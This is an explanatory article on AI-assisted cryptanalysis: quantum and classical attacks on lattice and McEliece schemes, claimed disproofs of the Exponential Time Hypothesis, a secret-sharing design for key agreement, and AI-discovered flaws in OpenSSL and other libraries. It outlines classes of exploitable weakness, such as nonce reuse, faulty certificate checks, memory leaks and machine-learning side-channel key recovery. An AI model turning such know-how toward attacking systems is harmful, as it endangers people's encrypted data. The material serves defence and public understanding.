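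In the same public statement, given to The Block (*A complete nothingburger*, 2026) and other outlets, Anthropic said it had tested whether the method could threaten widely deployed schemes and that "it could not". This is the company's account of its own search, and a failed search doesn't show that the method can't be extended to those schemes. CIRG agrees that the present attack is far from practical, which is stronger evidence because its members could check the papers themselves.

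### Why earlier attempts stopped short

Other researchers had already found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for closely related problems. In the dihedral coset problem, an attacker receives quantum states, each combining two numbers, x and x + s. The value of x varies between states, but s stays the same. Measuring a state reveals only one of its two numbers, so the attacker has to combine many states to work out s.

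An attacker can turn an LWE problem into states of this kind. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, found a fast method for a generalised version of the dihedral coset problem, but it needs more states than anyone knows how to extract from LWE. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026) extended the approach to rings but had the same shortage of states.

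AI also contributed to *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a July conversation with the paper's author. The paper again does not give an attack on LWE, because the algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean states and the known conversions supply only a polynomial number. Anthropic's result goes further because it applies directly to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. One independent reviewer told NPR that Anthropic's result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

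### Unstructured lattices

The other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says that the four papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and that they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Links between problems can be reassuring because if any method for breaking a scheme would also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, the scheme is probably hard to break, though nobody has proved that the older problem is hard.

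Anthropic also reported no new attack on unstructured lattices and no new attack that runs on ordinary computers. Someone who wanted to avoid the new algorithm could therefore keep using LWE without the blocks, though it would be slower and take more space. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) calls unstructured lattices a slower alternative that CIRG thinks may be harder to attack.

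Proofs that structured lattice problems are hard can also mislead. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) shows that finding the shortest vector is extremely hard in general for the kind of ring that ML-KEM uses, if a vector's length means its largest coordinate. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's result, because cryptography relies on the easier task of finding a fairly short vector, with length measured in the ordinary way. A fast algorithm for that task can exist even if finding the shortest vector is intractable.

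### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, AI models had produced a result about ordinary computers that cryptographers also had to consider. The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2^n possible combinations of values. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm that solves 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

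On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a paper presenting its model's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic published another a few hours later. Each company dates its model's discovery to 16 October. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) points out that OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions, which is generally harder than finding one.

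Neither algorithm is useful for solving real 3-SAT problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of about 2^(n × log log n / √log n), leaving out constants. By that formula, the exponent falls to half of n only when there are 2^256 (roughly 10^77) variables. By the paper's own calculation, which uses a simplified model, algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems until there are about 2^6000 variables. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented table.

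Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. They wrote that nobody should treat their involvement as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. In November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treated the hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* without waiting for the review's outcome, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) described the two preprints only as claiming to refute it.

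Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. Such an algorithm could matter at ordinary sizes. With c = 0.9 and n = 512, it would cut the exponent from 512 to about 274, again leaving out constants. The new algorithms don't lower the exponent to n^c for any fixed c below 1, so they don't refute this hypothesis.

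The disproof of ETH doesn't by itself break encryption. Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether encryption systems were affected, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident they weren't. The speedup is also easy to lose when translating another problem into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search* gives examples where the obvious translation turns n choices into roughly n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the entire speedup.

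Some researchers have nevertheless built on OpenAI's disproof to attack structured lattices. IT-Administrator mentions recent attacks, separate from Anthropic's algorithm, that run on ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. They are slightly subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. But if the speedup resembles the one for 3-SAT, it would be zero at a size of 512, because √log₂ 512 is 3 and log₂ log₂ 512 is about 3.2. So these attacks give theorists another reason to question structured lattices, but they don't let anyone read ML-KEM traffic.

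### Why so many claims fail

Claims to have broken lattice cryptography are common and often turn out to be wrong. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in its ninth step, and Chen said he didn't know how to fix it (*New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024).

In a 2026 preprint, Luo claimed to break the lattice schemes ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and NTRU. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) describes two fatal objections. Daniel Apon noticed that the quantity the attack computed for ML-KEM didn't depend on the secret key. The attack would compute the same answer for two people with the same public coefficients but different secrets, so the answer can't reveal either secret. Thomas Espitau added that the method outputs a single ring element, while the problem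 requires a short vector of several.

In a draft also from 2026, Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem and, with it, attacks on some forms of plain LWE. To prove one lemma, Simon assumed that the values the algorithm would encounter had a kind of statistical independence that uniformly random values have. Simon later acknowledged the mistake and substantially rewrote the proof. *Beyond LWE*, published in October, still treats a break of the dihedral coset problem as hypothetical.

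Anthropic tried to rule out such mistakes with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The main lattice paper's principal claims were published in Lean, according to Root.cz. Lean should catch a faulty step like Chen's or an unjustified assumption like Simon's, which makes the lattice papers considerably more credible than an unchecked preprint.

But the computer checks only the statement written in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof about ETH establishes a slightly weaker bound than the published paper, though still enough to disprove the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expects that proof to survive review, but told reporters that people must still check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. For example, a computer might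 verify every step of Luo's calculation, but the calculation would still compute something unrelated to the key.

A correct theorem also doesn't establish what the attack would do to a real system. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes this point about verified proofs in general. A proof that the cost grows quasi-polynomially doesn't give the cost at n = 256, which someone has to calculate separately. Nobody can test the algorithm by running it at a meaningful size. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits said such findings are hard to verify because the machines don't exist yet.

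### A weakened foundation or a curiosity

Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Helius, called the release a "nothingburger" that had needlessly frightened people. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth. But he praised Anthropic for testing lattices with the best tools available, because failed attempts to break a scheme are the main reason to trust it.

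Others thought the result weakened the case for structured lattices. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in them, but still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, said much the same in CryptoPotato's *Anthropic's Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?*, and asked whether data collected now could be readable decades later. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, said the release vindicated Bitcoin and Ethereum's decision to plan for signatures built only from hash functions. He had an interest in that conclusion, but such signatures do avoid lattices.

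Mumtaz and Vaikuntanathan are right that the attack doesn't change whether ML-KEM protects a file or a conversation today, because it is slower than guessing the key. The concern is how long that will last. Before November, the designers could say that the best attacks ignored the structure. That is still true at the sizes in use, but no longer at every size, and the attack on HAWK in July also exploited a symmetry that came from its ring. Two results from one company are too few to establish a trend. An improved algorithm that beats the older attacks at n = 256 would be much stronger evidence against the standards than anything published so far.

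## What would follow if all public-key encryption failed

The attacks of July and November each concerned one kind of mathematics. A September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers considers a much broader failure, in which AI shows that public-key encryption is impossible in general, or breaks schemes so often that nobody can rely on it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The essay presents such a failure as a scenario worth preparing for, and proposes another way for browsers and messaging apps to agree on keys.

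### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Some problems have answers that are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku, or test an encryption key by trying it on the ciphertext. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP, and the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, where "quickly" means in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard NP problems turn out to be.

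In Algorithmica, P equals NP, so anyone who can check a key can also find it. The lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) list "No secrets" among Algorithmica's features. In Heuristica, some problems are hard but typical ones are easy, so an attacker could find almost any key chosen at random.

Pessiland has plenty of hard problems but no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that people there can create hard problems, but not ones they know the answers to. Problems without known answers are useless for encryption, because the owner of a key must be able to do what everyone else cannot.

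One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, and they are enough to build symmetric encryption, hash functions and digital signatures. But Cryptomania is the only one of these worlds where two strangers can agree on a secret while someone listens.

| World | How hard problems are | Symmetric encryption and signatures | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Anything quick to check is quick to solve | No | No |
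| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but typical ones are easy | No | No |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but there are no one-way functions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |

These categories are a poor guide to actual running times. Knodel points out that even if P equalled NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as quick, but for n = 256 it would need 2^800 steps. The algorithms behind the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October are even slower for large n, so they don't show that we are in Algorithmica.

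Most cryptographers doubt that we live in any of the first three worlds. There are so many ways to scramble data that it would be surprising if all of them could be undone. We appear to live in Cryptomania only because nobody has published a practical attack on the public-key schemes we use.

### The argument for Minicrypt

Only a few mathematical structures support public-key encryption. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, and the alternatives have had failures too. AI Frontiers suggests that these failures may share a cause: any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret in public may also let an eavesdropper work it out. The essay doesn't prove this conjecture.

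AI is relevant because it could add so much labour to the search for attacks, and because attacks are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Developers can weaken a cipher until a model can just barely break it, then gradually strengthen it for later models.

Public-key encryption could become unusable even without proof that we live in Minicrypt. Even many successful attacks wouldn't prove that, because someone might still invent a scheme that works. According to NIST figures that the essay cites, replacing an algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years. The US government's current plan is faster, but MeriTalk reports that it gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish keys, and until 2035 for the rest. If AI broke a new scheme every five years, the world would always be using a broken one.

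### SIKE

SIKE used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each user's secret was a path of these maps between two public curves. The one-hour attack of 2022 came from researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, weeks after NIST had named SIKE as one of four additional candidates for standardization. Gizmodo reported in *Supposedly Quantum-Proof Encryption Cracked by Basic-Ass PC* that the attack needed only a single processor core. SIKE's designers had intended even the smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128.

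The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. The theorem describes what happens when one "glues" two elliptic curves into a more complicated object, and when the gluing fails. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used it to test guesses about the secret path one step at a time. If a path has 100 steps with three choices at each, there are about 5 × 10^47 possible paths, but someone who can check each step separately needs at most 300 tests.

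Castryck and Decru found the attack without AI. But Kani's theorem had been in print for 25 years, and he had not been thinking about cryptography when he wrote it. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature might be good at noticing such connections. The attack also needed extra points that SIKE published to let two users arrive at the same key. It didn't work on isogeny schemes that publish no such points, so even this sudden break didn't defeat the whole family.

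### McEliece

McEliece dates from 1978 and had a reputation as the most conservative choice. It uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. The sender encodes a message with the public key and then deliberately flips some of the bits, 64 out of 3,488 in the smallest version of the modern scheme, Classic McEliece. The key's owner knows a hidden structure in the code that makes the errors easy to remove. The code looks random to everyone else, and nobody knows an efficient way to remove errors from a random code.

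Decades of work had done little to improve the standard attack, which ignores the hidden structure. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2025), breaking the smallest version this way would take 2^156.96 operations with ideas from the 1980s and 2^150.59 with everything known by 2025, about 80 times fewer.

*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) described a way to tell a McEliece public key from random data with much less computation than earlier methods. The test leaves out one column of the key, finds the polynomials of a certain type that fit all the other columns, and checks whether they also fit the missing one. In the same way, if ten points lie on a parabola, the parabola through nine of them also passes through the tenth, which would be very unlikely if the points were scattered at random.

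The new test for telling Classic McEliece keys from random data would take between 2^114 and 2^124 operations, depending on the version, according to *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026). The best earlier test would take between 2^298 and 2^691. The new test would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of memory. Recognising a key doesn't decrypt anything, and the designers of Classic McEliece never claimed that its keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues extended the test to decrypt messages, but the extension rests on unproven assumptions, and they describe the resources it would need as "far beyond practical reach".

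AI Frontiers relies on a stronger claim, that preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find the key below NIST's security thresholds. *Bit Operation Cost of “Holdout” Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) gives such estimates, which assume that the tests identify enough of the key's hidden values.

| Version of Classic McEliece | Standard attack | Key recovery, if the assumption holds |
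|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2^151 | 2^126.77 |
| Largest | 2^287 | 2^137.48 |

Breaking the smallest version would still take more than four trillion years at 10^18 operations a second. Cryptographers should worry more about how little security the largest version adds. It used to be about 2^136 times harder to break than the smallest, but by Saarinen's figures it is now about 1,700 times harder.

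Estimates like these can be badly wrong. *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) proposed recovering the key from essentially a single run of the test. Days later, *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) argued that Vedenev had counted the same information many times. Vedenev assumed that each additional column would add many independent equations, but in experiments the later columns added only one each. By Apon's calculation, Vedenev's attack on the largest version would take more than 2^1500 operations.

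AI played a limited part in the August attack. Ghoshal and colleagues say the main idea came from human trial and error while they were trying to build something else. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, improved the efficiency, drafted some of the proofs and wrote code for experiments. This fits the claim that AI multiplies the available labour, but AI didn't find the break by itself.

### One family or all of them

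A break in one family doesn't imply a break in the others. The August attack doesn't cover every code-based scheme. It detects a hidden structure, and HQC, the code-based scheme that NIST chose as a backup, doesn't hide one. The November result on lattices was similarly limited. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic's work made unstructured lattices look more secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. These attacks haven't revealed a common cause that would break every family.

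An attack is easy to verify only if someone can run it. Ghoshal and colleagues couldn't properly test the McEliece decryption method, because even the smallest suitable example required solving a system of equations with a dimension of about 2^27, or 134 million. A model can get clear feedback on toy versions, but success on those may not carry over to the real scheme.

Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. HAWK, for instance, failed before anyone had deployed it. If the remaining candidates survive attacks by AI, people will have better reason to trust them. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in Minicrypt. His argument is also about choosing algorithms for the future, which won't protect messages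 that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but don't pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't name the systems. According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the accompanying guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken, but nobody has confirmed this. The National Security Agency advised moving faster to post-quantum encryption. That includes ML-KEM, which is itself public-key encryption, so the agency evidently doesn't believe that all public-key encryption has failed.

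### Buterin's forecast

In early October 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said there was a good chance that AI-driven mathematics would seriously weaken lattice-based cryptography within two years. He was replying to Justin Drake, who had warned that the elliptic-curve signatures protecting cryptocurrency might fail before quantum computers arrive, and in the worst case within months. OpenAI had just published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026).

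Buterin's example was factoring. RSA would be secure with 64-byte keys if naive factoring methods were the best available, but it needs keys of nearly 400 bytes because mathematicians found much better methods. In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, he calls a comparable improvement in attacks on lattice-based encryption "very plausible" if AI compresses 50 years of mathematics into two.

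This is a more modest prediction than the end of public-key encryption. RSA survived better factoring methods because people could use keys about six times longer, and Buterin recommends larger parameters for lattices too. But longer keys protect only new messages. If the improvement came in 2028, an attacker could perhaps read what people had encrypted with today's smaller keys.

The November result partly supports Buterin, because it weakened confidence in structured lattices. He called it "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, and said the industry needed alternatives at least as a backup. But Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said the attack was still very far from practical. Nobody has shown that AI will make it practical in two years, and Buterin did not explain how he arrived at that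 figure.

He would like Ethereum to depend only on hash functions, which have less structure to exploit. That works for signatures but not for public-key encryption, which, as he noted, mathematicians have long known cannot be built from hashes alone. The same limit separates Minicrypt from Cryptomania.

### Agreeing on keys in Minicrypt

Much of daily computing would continue. Companies could still sign software updates, and people could still use cryptocurrencies, once both systems had switched to signatures that don't depend on the broken mathematics.

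Starting a private conversation would be harder. When someone first messages another person on Signal, the app uses both people's public keys to make a shared secret, and neither of them has to trust the company. Without public-key encryption, they would first have to share a key through some other secure channel. Two friends could meet and scan a code from each other's phones, but a journalist couldn't safely hear from an unknown source who had only the journalist's username.

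Web users can't meet every website's operator in person to exchange keys. A million users and a thousand websites make a billion pairs, each needing its own key. AI Frontiers proposes a trusted intermediary that shares one key with each user and one with each site. The user's key might come on a physical card, much as a SIM card holds a secret shared with the phone company. When Ana visits her bank's website, the intermediary generates a session key and sends her a copy encrypted with her key and the bank a copy encrypted with its key. Ana and the bank then use AES as before, and her browser could look much the same.

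But the intermediary knows the session key, so it could read everything Ana sends or impersonate her. A government could order it to do either, or to cut people off or check their age. The essay compares this to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government proposed in the 1990s and whose keys it would have held. Few people adopted the chip, partly because they could use public-key encryption instead, an option they would not have in Minicrypt. All of this assumes that the public finds out about the break, which an intelligence agency might keep secret.

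### Splitting the key among five providers

The essay suggests limiting this power by using several intermediaries in different countries and requiring, for example, any three of five to cooperate to construct a session key. It doesn't specify a protocol, but Shamir's secret sharing is a standard method that could work.

Suppose Ana's browser picks the session key 7 and works with remainders after division by 23. It chooses two more random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². It then sends one value to each provider, encrypted with the key they share:

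| Provider | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

Each provider passes its share to the bank, and the bank can recover the key from any three. With the first three shares, it calculates 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 11 = −16, then adds 23 to get the key, 7. The connection still works if two providers are offline.

Two dishonest providers learn nothing. If the first two combine their shares, 12 and 21, the key could still be any number from 0 to 22. A key of 7 would mean that the third share is 11, a key of 8 would mean that it is 12, and so on, and they have no way to tell which is right. Real keys would be far longer, but the reasoning is the same. It doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve, so no advance in mathematics could help them. (An attacker might still break the AES encryption that carries the shares. In Minicrypt, people can build some secure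 symmetric cipher, but AES need not be one.)

However, any three providers could reconstruct the key together, and governments that share intelligence might persuade three of them to do it. This makes the system weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which requires no trust in any provider. AI Frontiers calls on browser makers and governments to design such a system now, because a hurried replacement would probably have fewer protections. The system would be expensive and might never be needed, but working out a standard would cost much less than sending everyone a card.

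### Which stored data would stay safe

Disks, backups and password vaults that rely only on symmetric encryption would stay safe as long as the cipher held, just as they would if only RSA were broken. Old encrypted email and recorded web sessions would become readable, including sessions that used ML-KEM. Recorded messages from an app like Signal would also become readable if the attacker could work forward from the first shared secret.

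Owners could use symmetric keys to re-encrypt the files they still have, but this wouldn't protect copies that other people had already taken. The problem is especially serious on blockchains, where anyone can copy the data and nobody can delete it. Some cryptocurrency privacy systems publish encrypted notes about payments on the blockchain, and Buterin advises their designers to send the notes privately instead.

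## Flaws that AI finds in cryptographic software

Errors in the software that implements cryptographic algorithms are much more common than flaws in the algorithms themselves. Some of these errors expose private data, whereas none of the published attacks that AI has found on algorithms lets anyone read it. Anthropic and the security company AISLE have used AI to look for errors in widely used cryptographic libraries, and the libraries' maintainers have confirmed and fixed dozens of them.

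These errors are easy to miss because the software often seems to work. A program that encrypts badly still turns a message into gibberish and back, so ordinary tests pass. "Fuzzing", which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes, also misses many cryptographic errors because they don't cause a crash. Finding them requires comparing what the code does with what its programmers intended. Mythos Preview can do this reliably, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

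### Reused one-time values

AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting messages with AES, needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message. The program uses the key and the nonce to produce a string of random-looking bits, then compares the string with the message bit by bit. The ciphertext has a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If the string is 0110 and the message is 1010, the ciphertext is 1100.

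If the program reuses a nonce with the same key, it produces the same string. A second message, 0011, becomes 0101. The two ciphertexts differ in the same places as the two messages, the first and last bits. An eavesdropper who knows the first message, perhaps because it is a standard form, can therefore work out the second without the key. Reusing a nonce can also let an attacker forge messages.

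An AES-GCM nonce normally has 96 bits. If a program picks nonces at random, the chance of any repeat among four billion messages is about one in eight billion. But if a programming error leaves only 32 of those bits random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 messages.

OpenSSL (2026), which maintains the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed an error of this type in June. The error was in AES-OCB, a less common encryption mode related to AES-GCM. One function ignored the application's nonce, so every message encrypted under the same key used the same nonce. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the error, and OpenSSL rated it Moderate. Only applications that used AES-OCB through this function were affected. The function's documentation advises against using it, and web connections don't use AES-OCB.

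### Faulty certificate checks

A browser that connects to a bank has to check the bank's certificate. If it gets the check wrong, it may set up working encryption with an impostor. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a program for making secure web connections that didn't check certificates at all. The program was part of one of three related projects, and researchers had studied at least one of the three using formal verification (mathematical proofs about how code behaves).

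Gaynor also found a faulty check in OpenSSL. When an organisation replaces its root certificate, which vouches for all its others, software should use the old root to verify the new one. Because of a typo, OpenSSL used the new certificate instead, so the check proved almost nothing. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity because an attacker would already need privileged credentials.

### Memory that leaks keys

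The best-known flaw of this type is Heartbleed, which had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when researchers disclosed it in April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection was still open. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that it was correct. Someone could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. This sometimes included passwords or the server's private key.

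In September 2026, OpenSSL fixed a flaw with a similar effect. The flaw affected DTLS, a version of the web's encryption protocol that some video calls and private networks use. If the library had to resend one message while partway through sending another, it could start reading from the wrong place and send unrelated memory to the other side. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* rates the flaw High. It credits security researcher Laurent Gaffie and doesn't mention AI.

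### Mythos Preview's findings

In April, Carlini and colleagues announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in "the world's most popular cryptography libraries". The errors were in the code for AES-GCM and for TLS and SSH, the protocols that protect web connections and remote logins. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. The announcement didn't give the number of errors, name the libraries or explain what was wrong with the AES-GCM code.

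The researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an environment isolated from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. They assigned different files to different copies of the model, then asked a final copy whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. They said developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found across all the software they tested.

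For three of the cryptographic flaws, Anthropic published only hashes of its reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company had it in April. But a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real. One of the three, a critical flaw that let attackers bypass certificate checks, became public on the day of the announcement.

The company behind wolfSSL, a library common in small devices, has confirmed some of the findings. It says Mythos Preview's reports led to eight CVEs (public identifiers for security flaws) and prompted a new release, which covered 22 CVEs in all, one rated Critical and ten High. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other models, including Claude Opus, but none had found the flaws that Mythos Preview reported.

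### Audits of OpenSSL

AISLE began reporting flaws in OpenSSL in 2025. Its researcher Stanislav Fort puts the total at 20 by April 2026 in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. AISLE sells its system, so it benefits from a high count, but OpenSSL published and fixed the flaws and credited the company's researchers.

| OpenSSL releases | Flaws | Severity | Reported by AISLE or Anthropic |
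|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | Two of AISLE's three were Moderate | 3 by AISLE |
| January 2026 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 12 by AISLE |
| April 2026 | 7 | AISLE's five were all Low | 5 by AISLE, one of them also by Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 18 | 1 High, 5 Moderate, 12 Low | 8 by Anthropic or with its help, 2 by AISLE |
| August to November 2026 (version 3.5 only) | 31 | 1 High, 3 Moderate, 27 Low | At least 1 by AISLE |

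The January severities come from heise online's *OpenSSL*. Some of the flaws had several independent finders.

The credits don't always show how much AI contributed. In June, OpenSSL credited Claude only for the High-severity flaw, which a researcher at the security company Calif found in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic. It credited the other seven flaws in Anthropic's count to Gaynor, sometimes alongside other people. He also co-wrote the April announcement, so he may well have used Mythos Preview, but OpenSSL doesn't say whether he did.

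OpenSSL published at least 68 flaws in 2026. When AISLE (2025) announced its first three, only four OpenSSL flaws had received CVEs in 2025. More people are now searching with better tools, and three of the flaws published in January dated from 1998 to 2000, so the increase doesn't mean that the code got worse.

Most of the flaws wouldn't let anyone read encrypted data. Of the 31 since August, 22 mainly let an attacker crash or overload a system. Three allow some kind of forgery, and six could leak memory or information about a key, though one of those leaks only a single byte.

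### Power and timing

An attacker can sometimes recover a key by measuring the device that uses it, even if the program gives correct answers and has no memory errors. This is called a side-channel attack. A chip's power use and the time some programs take both vary slightly with the data they handle.

An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. If power measurements let an attacker test each byte separately, the attacker has only 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities to test instead of 2^128. This is difficult because the signal in the measurements is faint and noisy.

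Machine learning helps pick out the signal. The attacker buys a device of the same model, runs it with known keys and records its power use. They train a neural network on these recordings to estimate how likely each byte value is, then use it on recordings from the victim's device. Suppose each recording makes the right value look twice as likely as any of the 255 wrong ones. After ten recordings, the right value has a probability of about 80%, and after twenty, more than 99.9%.

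The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a neural network that recovered an AES key from a single recording of a device's power use, although the device had protections against such attacks. Older methods can need millions of recordings. The review also cites a laboratory experiment that recovered a key from electromagnetic signals 25 metres away, but real buildings have more interference.

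All this requires the attacker to have access to the device, or at least be near it, while it is using the key. Someone who has only copied an encrypted backup from a server has nothing to measure. Someone who has stolen a laptop has a better chance, unless its chip doesn't use the disk key until the PIN is entered.

An attacker can sometimes measure timing over a network, but network delays usually vary far more than the encryption time does. OpenSSL repaired three timing leaks in September, all in elliptic-curve code. It described one as so small that an attacker would need a large number of measurements. AI can also find such leaks by reading the source code, without measuring anything. One of the first three flaws that AISLE found in OpenSSL was a timing leak.

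### Which data each flaw exposes

| Flaw | Data at rest | Live connections | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused nonce | Files and recordings that share a key and nonce | Messages that share a key and nonce | Sometimes, by forging messages |
| Faulty certificate check | Nothing directly | Whatever the victim sends to the impostor | Yes |
| Memory leak | Files whose keys leak | Passwords and messages in memory | Yes, if a signing key leaks |
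| Side channel | Whatever the recovered key protects | Whatever the recovered key protects | Yes, if it is a signing key |

As with weak keys, a patch can't protect ciphertext that was already copied if the program reused a nonce or leaked the key. After Heartbleed, website owners had to install the patch and replace their keys, but many only installed the patch.

Other flaws expose stored data only until the victim installs the patch. In June, OpenSSL fixed one that might have let an attacker decrypt old email by sending altered messages to the recipient's software and observing how it responded. Once the recipient installs the patch, the responses no longer help the attacker, so any email the attacker has copied but not yet decrypted is safe again. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity because it knew of no application that a remote attacker could exploit this way.

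### Patching and exploitation

Security experts often say that attackers seldom need to break the mathematics. The costs in Anthropic's experiments support this. A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of which would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 and can't decrypt anything.

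Even a flaw in a cryptographic library may be most useful for getting around encryption. The High-severity flaw from June was in code that checks signed messages. A malicious message could crash a program using the library, or possibly let the attacker run code in that program and read whatever it decrypts.

Defenders can use the same tools to repair the code first. OpenSSL's maintainers use AISLE's system to check proposed changes, and Fort says this stopped several flaws from reaching users in 2025. AISLE also wrote the patches for 10 of the 20 flaws it found. wolfSSL says it repairs a flaw within 36 hours of a report, on average. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first.

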